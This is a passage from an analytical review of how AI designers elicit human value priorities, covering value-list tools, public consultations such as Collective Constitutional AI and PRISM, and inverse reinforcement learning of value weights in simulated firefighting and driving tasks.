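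The gap between the two kinds of list is large enough to be credible, but the ratings of single values look unreliable. The same two students had rated the Axies values for the 2021 paper, where "care" and "representation" scored below 3 for the subjects whose lists they came from. In 2022 the low-scoring values were "representation" and three others, but not "care". "Control", which came from the Covid-19 list, now scored below 3 for Covid-19 and above 3 for energy.

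The lists also depend somewhat on who writes them. One Covid-19 group listed "economic prosperity" and the other listed the similar value "economic security", but only one group listed "acceptance of misbehavior". In the energy lists, one group's "fairness" corresponded to both "equal opportunities" and "regional benefits" in the other group's list. Liscio and colleagues call the lists consistent because every value in one was associated with at least one value in the other. This is a weak test, since a single opinion labelled with both values is enough to pass it. Citizens who later rank these values would answer somewhat different questions depending on which three people wrote the list.

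Axies may also need more expertise than its designers suggest when they say that annotators need not be design experts. All six annotators were researchers who worked on values, and all were highly educated, aged 20 to 35 and living in the Netherlands. Liscio and colleagues also warn that a list drawn from residents' opinions may not suit healthcare providers, who would need their own. Ten subjects with three stakeholder groups each would need 30 lists, or about 270 person-hours at the rate in the study. But some values applied to both subjects, and the researchers propose a shared repository so that designers can reuse them.

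Even 270 hours of labour is modest. But a finished list does not show how any one citizen ranks the values, and a program still cannot be used to determine which visiting rule is good for mental health.

### What experts have to write down

A hand-built alignment function is a grounding that an expert writes as a formula. In a neighbourhood group whose members do each other favours, an engineer might measure fairness by the gap between how much help each member gives and receives. The formula takes a minute to write, but under it, a member who has just had surgery scores as unfair because she needs more help than she can give. Most of the work is finding such cases and deciding what to do about them.

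Observing what people choose does not remove the need for this judgement. Liscio and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who installs solar panels, who may want sustainability, savings, both or neither. A program can't infer anything about the person's priorities from that choice unless it already has a link between solar panels and the values they promote. Experts have to supply that link, or someone has to derive it from what many people say, and either way it remains uncertain.

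Experts can avoid setting weights by putting the values in a strict order. The program then considers the second value only if two options tie on the first. This is quick to specify but crude, and in the earlier route example it picks the wrong road.

With GenEth, a program that Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson presented in 2014, experts don't have to write the decision rule themselves. Ethicists score both possible actions in a dilemma on the relevant duties, such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy, and say which is right. The program calculates how the two actions differ on each duty and searches for a general principle that fits all the verdicts.

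Suppose a care robot must decide whether to tell a nurse that a patient has refused her medicine. From a handful of verdicts, GenEth might infer that the robot should tell the nurse if doing so scores at least two points higher on preventing harm, or if it scores one point higher on preventing harm and no more than one point lower on respecting autonomy. (The numbers are invented.) If the ethicists add a case that this principle gets wrong, the program looks for another principle.

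The ethicists still have to choose the duties, score the actions and judge the cases. GenEth builds on their scores without checking them. If they score a missed antibiotic as one point of harm when it should be two, the program can find a principle that fits every verdict but still leaves some patients untreated.

Software offers less help with the later steps. *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (Shahin, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 51 published methods for building human values into software. Only 14 came with a tool that automated at least part of the work. Most of the 51 methods addressed requirements and design, and few addressed implementation or testing. The review covers work up to 2020, so it predates today's language models, which can write and test code. They could make a grounding much easier to program, but someone would still have to check whether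 it measures the right thing.

### Right weights, wrong grounding

An invented continuation of the nursing-home case shows the effect of such a mistake. Rule A allows visits every afternoon. Rule B allows them on two afternoons a week and sends volunteers to residents who have no visitors. The residents have said that mental health counts twice as much as safety, and the interviewers have recorded this correctly. An engineer then has to choose a measure of mental health, such as the amount of visiting time a rule allows or the share of residents who get a visit each week.

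| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health, measured by visiting time allowed | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Mental health, measured by residents visited | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Safety | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Total with visiting time (2 × mental health + safety) | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Total with residents visited (2 × mental health + safety) | 1.7 | 2.5 |

If the engineer uses visiting time as the measure, the program chooses rule A for everyone except people who weight safety more than 3.5 times as heavily as mental health (0.7 ÷ 0.2). Under rule A, four in ten residents see nobody all week, which is the loneliness the original remark was about. If the share of residents visited is the right measure, rule B is better for both mental health and safety, so nobody who cares about those values has a reason to prefer A, however they weight them.

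More interviews about priorities would not fix this, because the priorities were right. A nurse who looked at the result might spot the problem in minutes. The testing step therefore needs people who know the setting, and cutting it is a poor way to save hours.

### How many questions does a ranking take?

Setting weights usually starts with a ranking, and the obvious way to get one is to ask about every pair of values. A list of m values has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so five values require 10 questions, the 14 values in the longer Axies list for energy require 91, and 18 values require 153. If priorities can differ between contexts, ranking 18 values in ten contexts takes 1,530 questions per person, or more than four hours at ten seconds each.

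The sorting method from the previous section needs at most 59 questions to rank 18 values in one context. No method that relies on such two-way questions can guarantee a full ranking with fewer than 53, because there are about 6.4 quadrillion ways to order 18 values and each answer can at best halve the number still possible. After 52 halvings, more than one order could remain.

Reusing a person's ranking across contexts saves more labour. Once the person has ranked the values in one context, a program can check whether the order holds in another by asking them to compare only adjacent values, first with second, second with third, and so on. This takes 17 questions if the order is unchanged and more if it isn't.

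Another way to reduce the labour is to rank only the values that matter for the decision. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) describes a study of cultural values in which participants fill in general questionnaires once. For each later question, they select the relevant values from a list made for that question, add any that are missing, and rank their selection. A person who picks five values can sort them with at most eight comparisons.

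| Method for 18 values | One context | Ten contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every pair | 153 | 1,530 |
| Sort from scratch each time | at most 59 | at most 590 |
| Sort once, then check neighbours (order unchanged) | at most 59 | at most 212 |
| Pick five relevant values, then sort them | at most 8 | at most 80 |

At ten seconds per question, the last method takes about 13 minutes for ten contexts, plus the time to read the lists and choose from them. Designers also have to prepare a list for every context, so they take back some of the work from respondents.

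These counts are only for a ranking. To learn that mental health matters twice as much as safety, an interviewer has to ask about trade-offs, such as how much extra infection risk a resident would accept for another afternoon of visits. Such questions make sense only after someone has defined the grounding. However, none of them strictly needs a moderator, and the number of pairwise comparisons tests respondents' patience just as much in an online form as in a workshop.

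### Does moderation change the answers?

Liscio and colleagues criticised moderation in 2023 for limiting scale, but they also defend it in the same paper. They argue for guiding people because people can often express their values only in concrete situations, and because values can emerge during the process. They also think that people discover their own priorities by deliberating with others and by meeting people who rank values differently.

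A moderator's questions may be part of the measurement, in which case removing them changes the result. A woman whose mother lives in a nursing home may say at first that safety comes before everything, and a questionnaire would record that answer. When a moderator asks whether she would still say so if her mother had only six months to live, she may change her mind.

The second answer isn't necessarily better, because the same woman might have stuck with safety if the moderator had asked about an outbreak that killed eight residents. A careful moderator would ask about both situations, which takes longer, and a careful study would use several moderators to see whether their groups end up with different rankings. For a route planner, the first answer is probably good enough, since a driver who dislikes the result can change the settings. A visiting policy binds people who can't opt out, so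 the case for paying moderators is stronger.

Most of the evidence that moderation helps is about the quality of discussion. Liscio and colleagues say, citing earlier research, that deliberation on unmoderated online platforms is often poor because of polarisation and a lack of inclusivity. Their paper proposes future research and reports no experiment. Better discussion also doesn't prove that participants' priorities changed, or that the new priorities fit their behaviour better than the old ones.

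An experiment could test this. Researchers would randomly assign people to rank the values either alone or after a moderated session, have both groups rank them again a month later, and compare their answers with a real choice. A moderated group of 1,000 would need about 500 hours of moderator time, at the half hour per person assumed earlier. A ministry would have a reason to pay for moderation if the moderated rankings were steadier and predicted choices better, but it could send out a questionnaire instead if both groups ranked the values alike and their rankings predicted choices equally well.

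## How far have public consultations about AI values been scaled?

Organisers working without moderators have collected opinions about AI from far more people than any workshop could hold. The largest exercise recorded about 40 million decisions. Other organisers asked only about a thousand people but turned their answers into training instructions or company rules, with a good deal of editing.

### Forty million decisions about self-driving cars

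The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues described the results in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Millions of people in 233 countries and territories took part, in ten languages and without a moderator. Each session had 13 dilemmas.

The researchers chose in advance the nine features that the dilemmas would vary, including the number of people at risk, their ages and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Visitors had no way to say that a car should never sort people by age or social status.

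Each extra visitor cost the researchers almost nothing and made the country averages more precise, but the record for each visitor stayed short. A standard session had only two dilemmas designed to test age, for example, too few to show how many older lives someone would give up to save one child. The researchers offered their results as material for a debate on machine ethics and did not turn them into rules for a particular car.

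### How a thousand Americans wrote a constitution

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, asked far fewer people but trained a model on the results. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two organisations drew up a set of written principles, or "constitution", from the votes of 1,002 US adults. They then used Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model judges responses against the constitution and developers train it on those judgements.

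A survey company recruited a sample that matched the adult population on age, gender, income and geography. The researchers screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants voted on a modified version of Polis, a website where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements and can add their own. In pilots that began with an empty list, many participants were confused and proposed things outside the scope, so the researchers wrote 21 seed statements. Seven of these were directly inspired by principles that Anthropic already used. The researchers think the seeds hardly affected the outcome, since mainly the first few voters would have seen them, but they did not test this.

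Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, but these totals give 38. Their two opinion groups also add up to 1,094 people, more than the sample, so they may have counted voters in more than one way.

Moderators then cut the 1,127 statements to 275. They removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything too badly phrased to understand, and reworded what they could save. "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users." They also removed proposals that a constitution could not carry out, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which the chatbot had no means of doing. That was a reasonable technical decision, but it also meant that participants could not vote on a conflict between privacy and public safety.

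To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers did not simply count votes. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, and the researchers calculated a score called group-aware consensus:

consensus score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The shares estimate how likely a random member of each group is to agree. A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. The following two statements are invented, but the group sizes (708 and 386) are real.

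| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All voters who agree | Consensus score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98% | 70% | 88% | 0.69 | No |
| Second | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |

The first statement has more supporters overall but fails because it has less support in the smaller group. This partly answers the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The score protects the smaller opinion group from the larger one, but it doesn't protect a minority spread evenly across both. If a tenth of each group rejects a statement for religious reasons and everyone else agrees with it, the score is still 0.81 and the statement passes.

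The cut-off came from Anthropic's existing constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. The researchers wanted the public version to be about as long so that their training method would probably work without changes. Two people separately split the public's statements into single ideas, agreed on a common version, and took ideas from the top of the list until they had 95.

Three people then separately merged overlapping statements and settled their differences by discussion. For example, they combined one participant's request for "thoughtful and truthful answers" with another's for information given "in an honest manner". Finally, the researchers reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing responses, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

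Huang and colleagues acknowledge that many of these steps depended on their own judgement, but they do not report how many hours the steps took. Most of the work was set-up, which hardly grows with the number of participants, but moderation does grow. Participants contributed about 1.1 statements each, so a million participants would write over 1.1 million at the same rate. At ten seconds per statement, moderators would need about 3,100 hours to read them. Software could catch many of the duplicates, but someone would still have to decide what counts as irrelevant.

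### What the public's model did differently

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The "Public" model used the constitution from the consultation, and the "Standard" model used Anthropic's own. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

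| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU, % correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K, % correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness in human comparisons (rating points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |

The abilities of the two models were practically the same. On a test of social stereotypes, the Public model showed less bias in all nine categories, and the reduction was comparatively large for disability. Raters scored the Standard model 22 points higher on harmlessness, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. (The paper's table labels the same scores "harmfulness", so even the direction is a little uncertain.)

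The Public model's answers were also two to three percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions than the Standard model's, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues suspect that the public's demand for impartiality made the model refuse political questions more often, and a refusal does not resemble any group's opinions. The Public model refused questions about factual controversies less often than the Standard model did. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the Standard model declined to answer.

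These differences are consistent with the two constitutions, but they do not show that the Public model followed its own. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such a model follows a specific principle. The participants also did not say what should happen when two principles conflict. The researchers gave every principle the same weight and left such trade-offs to the model.

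Both were research models, but the consultation had a small effect on a product. In 2024, Anthropic reported in the Claude 3 model card that it had added a principle on disability rights taken from this work.

### A thousand people and OpenAI's rulebook

In 2023, OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants for ways of gathering democratic input on AI. One of them funded a method in which a chatbot interviews people about their values. OpenAI then ran its own consultations about the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

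In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between five and 20 prompts. All participants could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, gave reasons, scored criteria that the researchers had written, and added their own. A full ranking of four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, so each person supplied between 30 and 120.

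The researchers, not the participants, chose the prompts, picking ones on which people might reasonably differ. For each prompt, they generated three responses meant to cover different opinions and added one from GPT-4o. To compare the public's views with the Model Spec, they had a reasoning model rank the same responses as the document would require. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

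OpenAI tried two ways to turn those disagreements into new wording. In the automated version, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read all the material together and wrote the proposals, which a model then checked against participants' reasons. The researcher noticed things that the automated version missed, for instance that participants would want a model to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent. But OpenAI concedes that the researcher-led version scales less well and will not work as the number of participants grows. OpenAI does not report how many hours the researcher-led version took.

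This is better evidence for the complaint about human labour than any in the papers that make it. However, the labour here is interpretation after the participants have finished, and no one had to guide them while they answered.

Company reviewers made the final decisions, weighing the proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks that participants had no reason to consider, such as mass political persuasion. OpenAI adopted some changes to the Model Spec, deferred others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The participants had also judged behaviour without weighing principles against each other, so they might, for example, have accepted erotica without considering the safety of children.

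### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project has since set up regular international consultations. According to its *Global Dialogues*, it recruits participants through Prolific, an online panel, and they deliberate for 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, a platform where people write answers in their own words and vote on each other's. In reply to a reader's question, the project said that one round had surveyed 1,000 people from around 70 countries. Its *Global Dialogues Challenge* reports thousands of participants across all rounds, and anyone can use the data.

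A thousand people in 70 countries is an average of about 14 per country. That may be enough for a rough picture of world opinion, but comparing most pairs of countries would be close to guesswork.

The voting measures how common an opinion is. Agnew, the project's research director, reports that 49 participants agreed with one statement about how an AI had responded to them and 34 with another, and that nearly one in five people find a romantic relationship with an AI acceptable. These figures don't show what those people would give up for their opinions, or whether the groups of 49 and 34 overlapped. The organisation wants the results to steer model development and policy, but someone would have to interpret opinions in this form before they could become a rule.

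### Datasets that keep track of each person

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) keeps a separate record for each of its 1,500 participants, who were English speakers born in 75 countries. Participants first completed a survey on their background and on how they wanted an AI to behave. They then held up to about six conversations with language models on subjects they chose, and rated the responses on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, or about 46 ratings per person.

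Here participants wrote the prompts, and the organisers wrote rather little. They asked for some conversations about values and some about controversial subjects, and instructed the 21 models to keep their answers under 50 words. The task took 70 minutes on average, so the whole dataset used about 1,750 hours of participants' time, which cost about £15,750 at £9 an hour. Recruitment added to the work, because the organisers had to set up 33 separate national studies to stop a few countries from dominating the sample.

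Unlike most consultations, PRISM recorded both people's stated priorities and their reactions to actual responses. In the survey, participants rated how important it was that an AI be factual, creative, safe and so on. After each conversation, they rated how well their preferred response had done on the same attributes and how much each had mattered to their choice. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the survey ratings and those given after conversations. They suggest that the subject, the models or the design of the task may have weakened the relationship. For example, someone who rates creativity highly in general has little use for it when asking about abortion law. Whatever the reason, a system that relied on the survey ratings alone would often misjudge what a person wanted in a given conversation.

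In 2025, some of the same researchers invited participants back to find out how useful the individual records were. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings with one that also adapted to each person's own ratings. Participants from 52 countries, 530 in all, talked to both models without knowing which was which. They also talked to two comparison models, the original untuned one and a version that received a written description of the user.

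| Model | Chosen as best first response | Rating compared with the original (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three quarters of the improvement came from pooled ratings, and adapting to the individual added only 1.5 points. On the first response, the difference between the two trained models narrowly missed statistical significance. People may want much the same things from a chatbot, or 46 ratings may be too few to show how they differ.

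The ratings could also mostly reflect style. Each extra 100 characters in a first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57, and participants also rewarded flattery. The individually adapted model kept its advantage after a correction for length, so it had learned more than to write longer responses, but the experiment doesn't show that it had learned anyone's values.

In the follow-up, participants saw the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, even though their use of such systems had risen sharply. Nearly half edited their descriptions, but the edits were small on average. These results are encouraging for anyone worried about repeated surveys.

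### Nobody can choose an answer that isn't offered

PRISM's participants could rate only the responses that the models produced. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) argues that this leaves whole sets of values out of the data. Its example is a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all four responses are secular, a religious user's choice among them can't show a preference for an answer that draws on faith.

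The researchers tested this along two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression. When they drew four responses from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases and survival values in 30%. Instructing the model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Using 21 different models, as PRISM had done, helped much less than giving this instruction to a single model.

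Zhang and colleagues then used the instruction to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 choices by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median participant made 67 choices, each among four responses. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can compare different people's choices on the same prompt. This comparison is mostly impossible in PRISM because its participants wrote their own prompts.

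The larger dataset needed far more supervision. A language model drafted the shared prompts, and professionals translated 1,146 of them into the other languages. Every participant completed ten training tasks. Auditors read the explanations in a random sample of over 1,000 conversations, and the team removed more than 350 people who failed repeated quality checks. Participants over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff helped them by video call. The first wave of recruits was so unbalanced that the researchers recruited a second. Participants earned between $28 and $90 an hour, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the staff's hours.

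They also ran a separate survey of 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the same countries, and this time calculated a score for each person. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked one of four responses to each. The researchers had labelled three of the four by hand as leaning one way, leaning the other way or balanced. A person's score was the average of the labels on the responses they picked, on a scale such as 0 (fully traditional) to 1 (fully secular-rational). Scores varied widely within each country but hardly at all between countries.

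However, the individual scores are based on very few answers. About 14 of a person's 20 prompts would have concerned the two dimensions, or roughly seven each. The main analysis also excludes every case in which the participant chose the fourth response, a model's default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, which leaves a typical American with about three usable choices per dimension. With three choices, someone who picked among the labelled responses at random would score away from the midpoint about three times in four. Some of the variation between individuals must therefore be noise, even if much of it is real.

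### Why counting votes doesn't give priorities

A consultation can measure a population's views accurately but provide almost no information about how any one member ranks values. In Collective Constitutional AI, the typical voter judged 34 statements, about an eighth of the 275 left after moderation. Researchers can use the votes of similar people to estimate how that voter would have judged the rest, but those estimates are also about statements, not about how the voter ranks values.

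Agreement is also a poor guide to how people rank values. The two neighbours who disagreed about a street camera would each have voted for both privacy and safety, because they could support both statements without giving anything up. Huang and colleagues take the low polarisation in their data as a sign of common ground among Americans. It may partly reflect common ground, but everyone tends to agree with general statements that don't involve a trade-off.

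Another reason popular statements reveal little about individuals is that a yes-or-no question is most informative when half the people would answer each way. If nine in ten agree, an answer carries on average 0.47 times as much information, by the standard measure, as an answer to an evenly split question. Thirty-four such votes carry about as much information as 16 answers to evenly split questions, but ranking even ten values takes at least 22. The consensus score made this worse for anyone interested in priorities, since it kept the statements people agreed on and discarded the divisive ones. That is sensible for writing shared rules, but it removes the best evidence of how people differ.

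Group totals hide trade-offs in a similar way. Suppose 60% of respondents say that a chatbot should break a confidence to prevent violence. Perhaps 60% of people would always want this and the rest never would, or perhaps everyone would want it in the most serious 60% of cases. A public rule might reasonably be the same in both situations, but a personal assistant should treat its users differently in the first and alike in the second.

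The datasets that track individuals come closer to recording value priorities, because choosing among responses forces people to accept some drawbacks. But they don't record those priorities directly. To infer them, someone has to label what each response promotes, as Zhang and colleagues did by hand for two broad dimensions, and each person has to make enough choices to distinguish a pattern from chance. The responsible-AI survey by Jakesch and colleagues asked each respondent too few questions for that.

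| Consultation | People reached | Judgements per person | Human work for each new context | Can individual priorities be recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | Millions, 233 countries and territories | 13 dilemmas per session | Designing dilemmas and translating them; hours unreported | No, too few answers on each feature |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002, United States | 34 to 38 votes | Seeding, moderating, merging and rewording statements; hours unreported | No, votes do not compare values |
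| OpenAI's 2025 consultation | About 1,000, 19 countries | 5 to 20 rankings of four responses | Choosing prompts, writing criteria, drafting and reviewing rules; hours unreported | Hardly, since few prompts set the same values against each other |
| Global Dialogues (one round) | 1,000, around 70 countries | Unreported; sessions of 15 to 60 minutes | Preparing questions and interpreting answers; hours unreported | No, not from counts of agreement |
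| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | About 46 ratings | Recruiting by country and designing the survey; staff hours unreported | Partly, but stated importance matches later ratings only weakly |
| Zhang and colleagues' survey | 15,000, five countries | 20 choices | Writing, labelling and translating responses; hours unreported | Two broad dimensions, with a lot of noise |
| Community Alignment | 3,603, five countries | Median of 67 choices | Preparing prompts, training participants and auditing answers; staff hours unreported | Possibly for a few values, once someone labels the responses |

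## Can value priorities be learned from choices?

The roads a driver picks every day are evidence of her priorities, even if she never answers a question about them. The consultations described above also recorded choices, but organisers had to write the options, and someone would still have had to label which values each option promoted. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose to learn both the labels and the priorities, in two stages. First, experts judge which course of action serves each value better, and preference-based learning fits a score for that value to their judgements. Inverse reinforcement learning then searches for the weights on these values that would reproduce a person's behaviour, which, if it works, would make it unnecessary to interview that person.

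### What one choice reveals

In the route example, the highway is the better choice as long as efficiency counts less than 8/3 (about 2.7) times as much as sustainability. If a driver takes it because of these two values, her choice shows only that her weights meet this condition. The driver in the example gave efficiency double weight, but someone who weighted the two values equally, or who did not care about travel time at all, would also have taken the highway.

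If the two weights add up to 1, this choice puts the weight of efficiency somewhere between 0 and 0.73. Further choices can narrow the range. Suppose that at another junction the driver takes a road that is 0.4 better on efficiency and 0.4 worse on sustainability. Efficiency must then count for more than half, so its weight lies between 0.5 and 0.73. (The true figure is 0.67.)

An interviewer could choose each trade-off to halve the remaining range, and seven such questions would determine the weight to within 0.01. An observer has to wait for the driver to reach a suitable junction. Many junctions don't help, because one road is both quicker and more economical and so appeals to anyone who cares about either value.

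The inference also fails if the person chose for some other reason. A driver may avoid the city centre because cyclists make her nervous. If safety is not on the list of values, the fitted weights will overstate her concern about fuel.

### Learning a score for each value

The first stage produces the grounding. Behaviour alone is a poor source for it, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues show with a person who can take action a, b or c and always takes a. An observer learns that a serves the person's aims best but not whether b is better than c. The researchers therefore ask experts to compare pairs of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions such as the road segments of a trip. A trajectory's score on a value is the sum of the scores of its steps:

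A(trip) = R(segment 1) + R(segment 2) + …

For each pair, the expert gives a number y between 0 and 1 that states how much better the first trajectory serves the value. An answer of 0.5 is a tie. The method assumes that these answers follow a standard formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

y = exp A(first) ÷ (exp A(first) + exp A(second))

On sustainability, the highway scores −1.2 and the city route −2.0, so the correct answer for this pair is 0.69.

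A neural network starts with arbitrary scores and uses the same formula to calculate its own answer, p. The algorithm then adjusts the network to reduce the loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the expert's:

L = −average of [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the network at first scores both routes equally, p is 0.5, which is too low, so the adjustment raises the highway's score and lowers the city's. The loss for this pair is lowest when p equals 0.69, which happens only when the highway scores 0.8 higher than the city. The algorithm repeats this over batches of comparisons and trains a separate score for each value.

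Graded answers carry more information than a simple "the highway is greener." If the network learned only from the order of routes, it could put a gap of 0.1 between one pair and 10 between another, and no choice of weights could correct the uneven gaps. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that exact grades prevent this. If a chain of comparisons links all the routes, the learned scores can differ from the true ones only by the same constant for every route, which doesn't affect which route scores highest.

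Few experts could tell an answer of 0.69 from one of 0.75. The researchers suggest that people could instead rate each trajectory on a scale, with the ratings replacing A in the formula. Ratings of 4 and 2 would give y = 0.88. The fitted weights would then depend on the rating scale, just as they depend on the units of travel time.

### Fitting the weights to behaviour

The second stage keeps the scores fixed and treats a person's overall reward for each step as a weighted sum of them:

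R(person) = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

Only the weights are unknown. To find them, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapt an algorithm called Deep Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning:

1. Count how often the person takes each action in each state.
2. Start with a guess at the weights.
3. Work out how someone with those weights would behave.
4. Compare the two patterns of behaviour and correct the weights.
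5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.

The correction in step 4 amounts to

new weight = old weight + rate × (person's total on the value − simulated person's total on the value)

so a value gains weight if the real person achieves more of it than the simulated one.

Suppose there are only the two routes, and the search starts from weights of 0.8 for efficiency and 0.2 for sustainability. The simulated driver takes the city route. The real driver's highway trip is 0.3 worse on efficiency and 0.8 better on sustainability, so at a rate of 0.1 the weights move to 0.77 and 0.28, and then to 0.74 and 0.36. The simulated driver now takes the highway too, so the weights stop changing. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are 0.67 and 0.33, which happens to be correct. If the search had started from 0.5 and 0.5, the simulated driver would have taken the highway immediately and the weights would not have changed.

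The algorithm can also simulate people who choose better options more often without always choosing the best. In the simplest case, the probability of each option is proportional to the exponential of its total score. With weights of 2 and 1, the highway's total is 0.2 higher, so such a driver takes it 55% of the time. An exact frequency is much more useful than a single choice because it gives an equation instead of a limit:

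0.8 × weight of sustainability − 0.3 × weight of efficiency = 0.2

A junction with a different trade-off would give another equation, and the two together would determine both weights. However, an observer would need to record about 400 trips past the same junction to tell 55% from 50% with reasonable confidence. The equation also holds only if the driver chooses by this formula.

### Simulated firefighters and drivers

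Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, Firefighters, an agent deals with a fire in a tall building. The 1,200 states combine features such as the fire's intensity, the number of occupants and the firefighter's health. The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving lives at all costs. Containing a fire scores 0.8 on professionalism and 0.2 on proximity. Evacuating occupants scores 1.0 on proximity, but its professionalism score falls as the fire grows.

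Roadworld simulates drivers on part of Shanghai's real road network, with 714 road segments and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The researchers assigned each type of road a rate for fuel, discomfort and time, then multiplied these rates by each segment's length.

| | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 2 | 3 |
| Compared pairs per value | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| New pairs ordered correctly with the learned scores and true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
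| Sets of true weights tested | 6 | 10 |
| New pairs ordered correctly with the learned scores and learned weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |

In Firefighters, the learned weights were also within about 0.002 of the true ones.

These are excellent results, but the conditions were very favourable. A program, rather than an expert, made the comparisons by calculating each y from the true scores, so the answers contained no mistakes or rounding. Roadworld's scores were especially easy to learn because each was one of the three costs the network received as input.

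The researchers also fitted the weights to the agents' true policies, meaning the complete rules by which the agents chose, rather than to samples of their behaviour. This gave the learning algorithm the exact probability of each choice. The simulated firefighters chose with some randomness, and the algorithm modelled their choices with the same procedure that generated them. These two advantages probably explain much of its precision, and neither would be available with real people.

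The accuracy figures for Roadworld may overstate how well the method works for another reason. They come from randomly selected pairs of trajectories, and in some pairs one route is longer and slower and uses more fuel than the other, so almost any positive weights would rank the two correctly. A comparison with a fixed guess, such as equal weights for everyone, would show how much the fitting added, but the researchers do not report one.

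### Different weights, same routes

In Roadworld, the method reproduced every driver's routes, apart from ties between equally good ones, but often got the weights wrong. The table shows four of the ten cases, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

| True weights | Learned weights | New pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
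| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The driver in the top row gives fuel no weight, but the learned weights give it about 15%. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that sustainability and efficiency are correlated, since cars use less fuel on roads with higher travel speeds. A route that saves time therefore tends to save fuel, so more weight on one value can make up for less weight on the other.

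Priorities on time and fuel are hard to tell apart because even drivers at the two extremes differ little. On average, a driver who cares only about time uses 2.4% more fuel than one who cares only about fuel, while the fuel-only driver takes 1% longer. Comfort is easier to detect because a driver who cares only about comfort takes very different roads, using about 22% more fuel than the fuel-only driver and taking about 13% longer than the time-only driver.

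Correlation may not be the whole explanation. Roadworld's drivers always take the best route for their weights, so their choices only set limits on those weights, as in the two-route example, and the search can stop anywhere within the limits. In all eight cases where a driver's true weights for fuel and time differed, the learned weights were closer together than the true ones. If this happened with real drivers, the method would make people look more alike than they are. The same pattern would also cast doubt on the good result in the bottom row, since weights that drift towards equality will look accurate for a driver whose weights are equal. The published weights are averages over ten runs, so single runs may have been further off.

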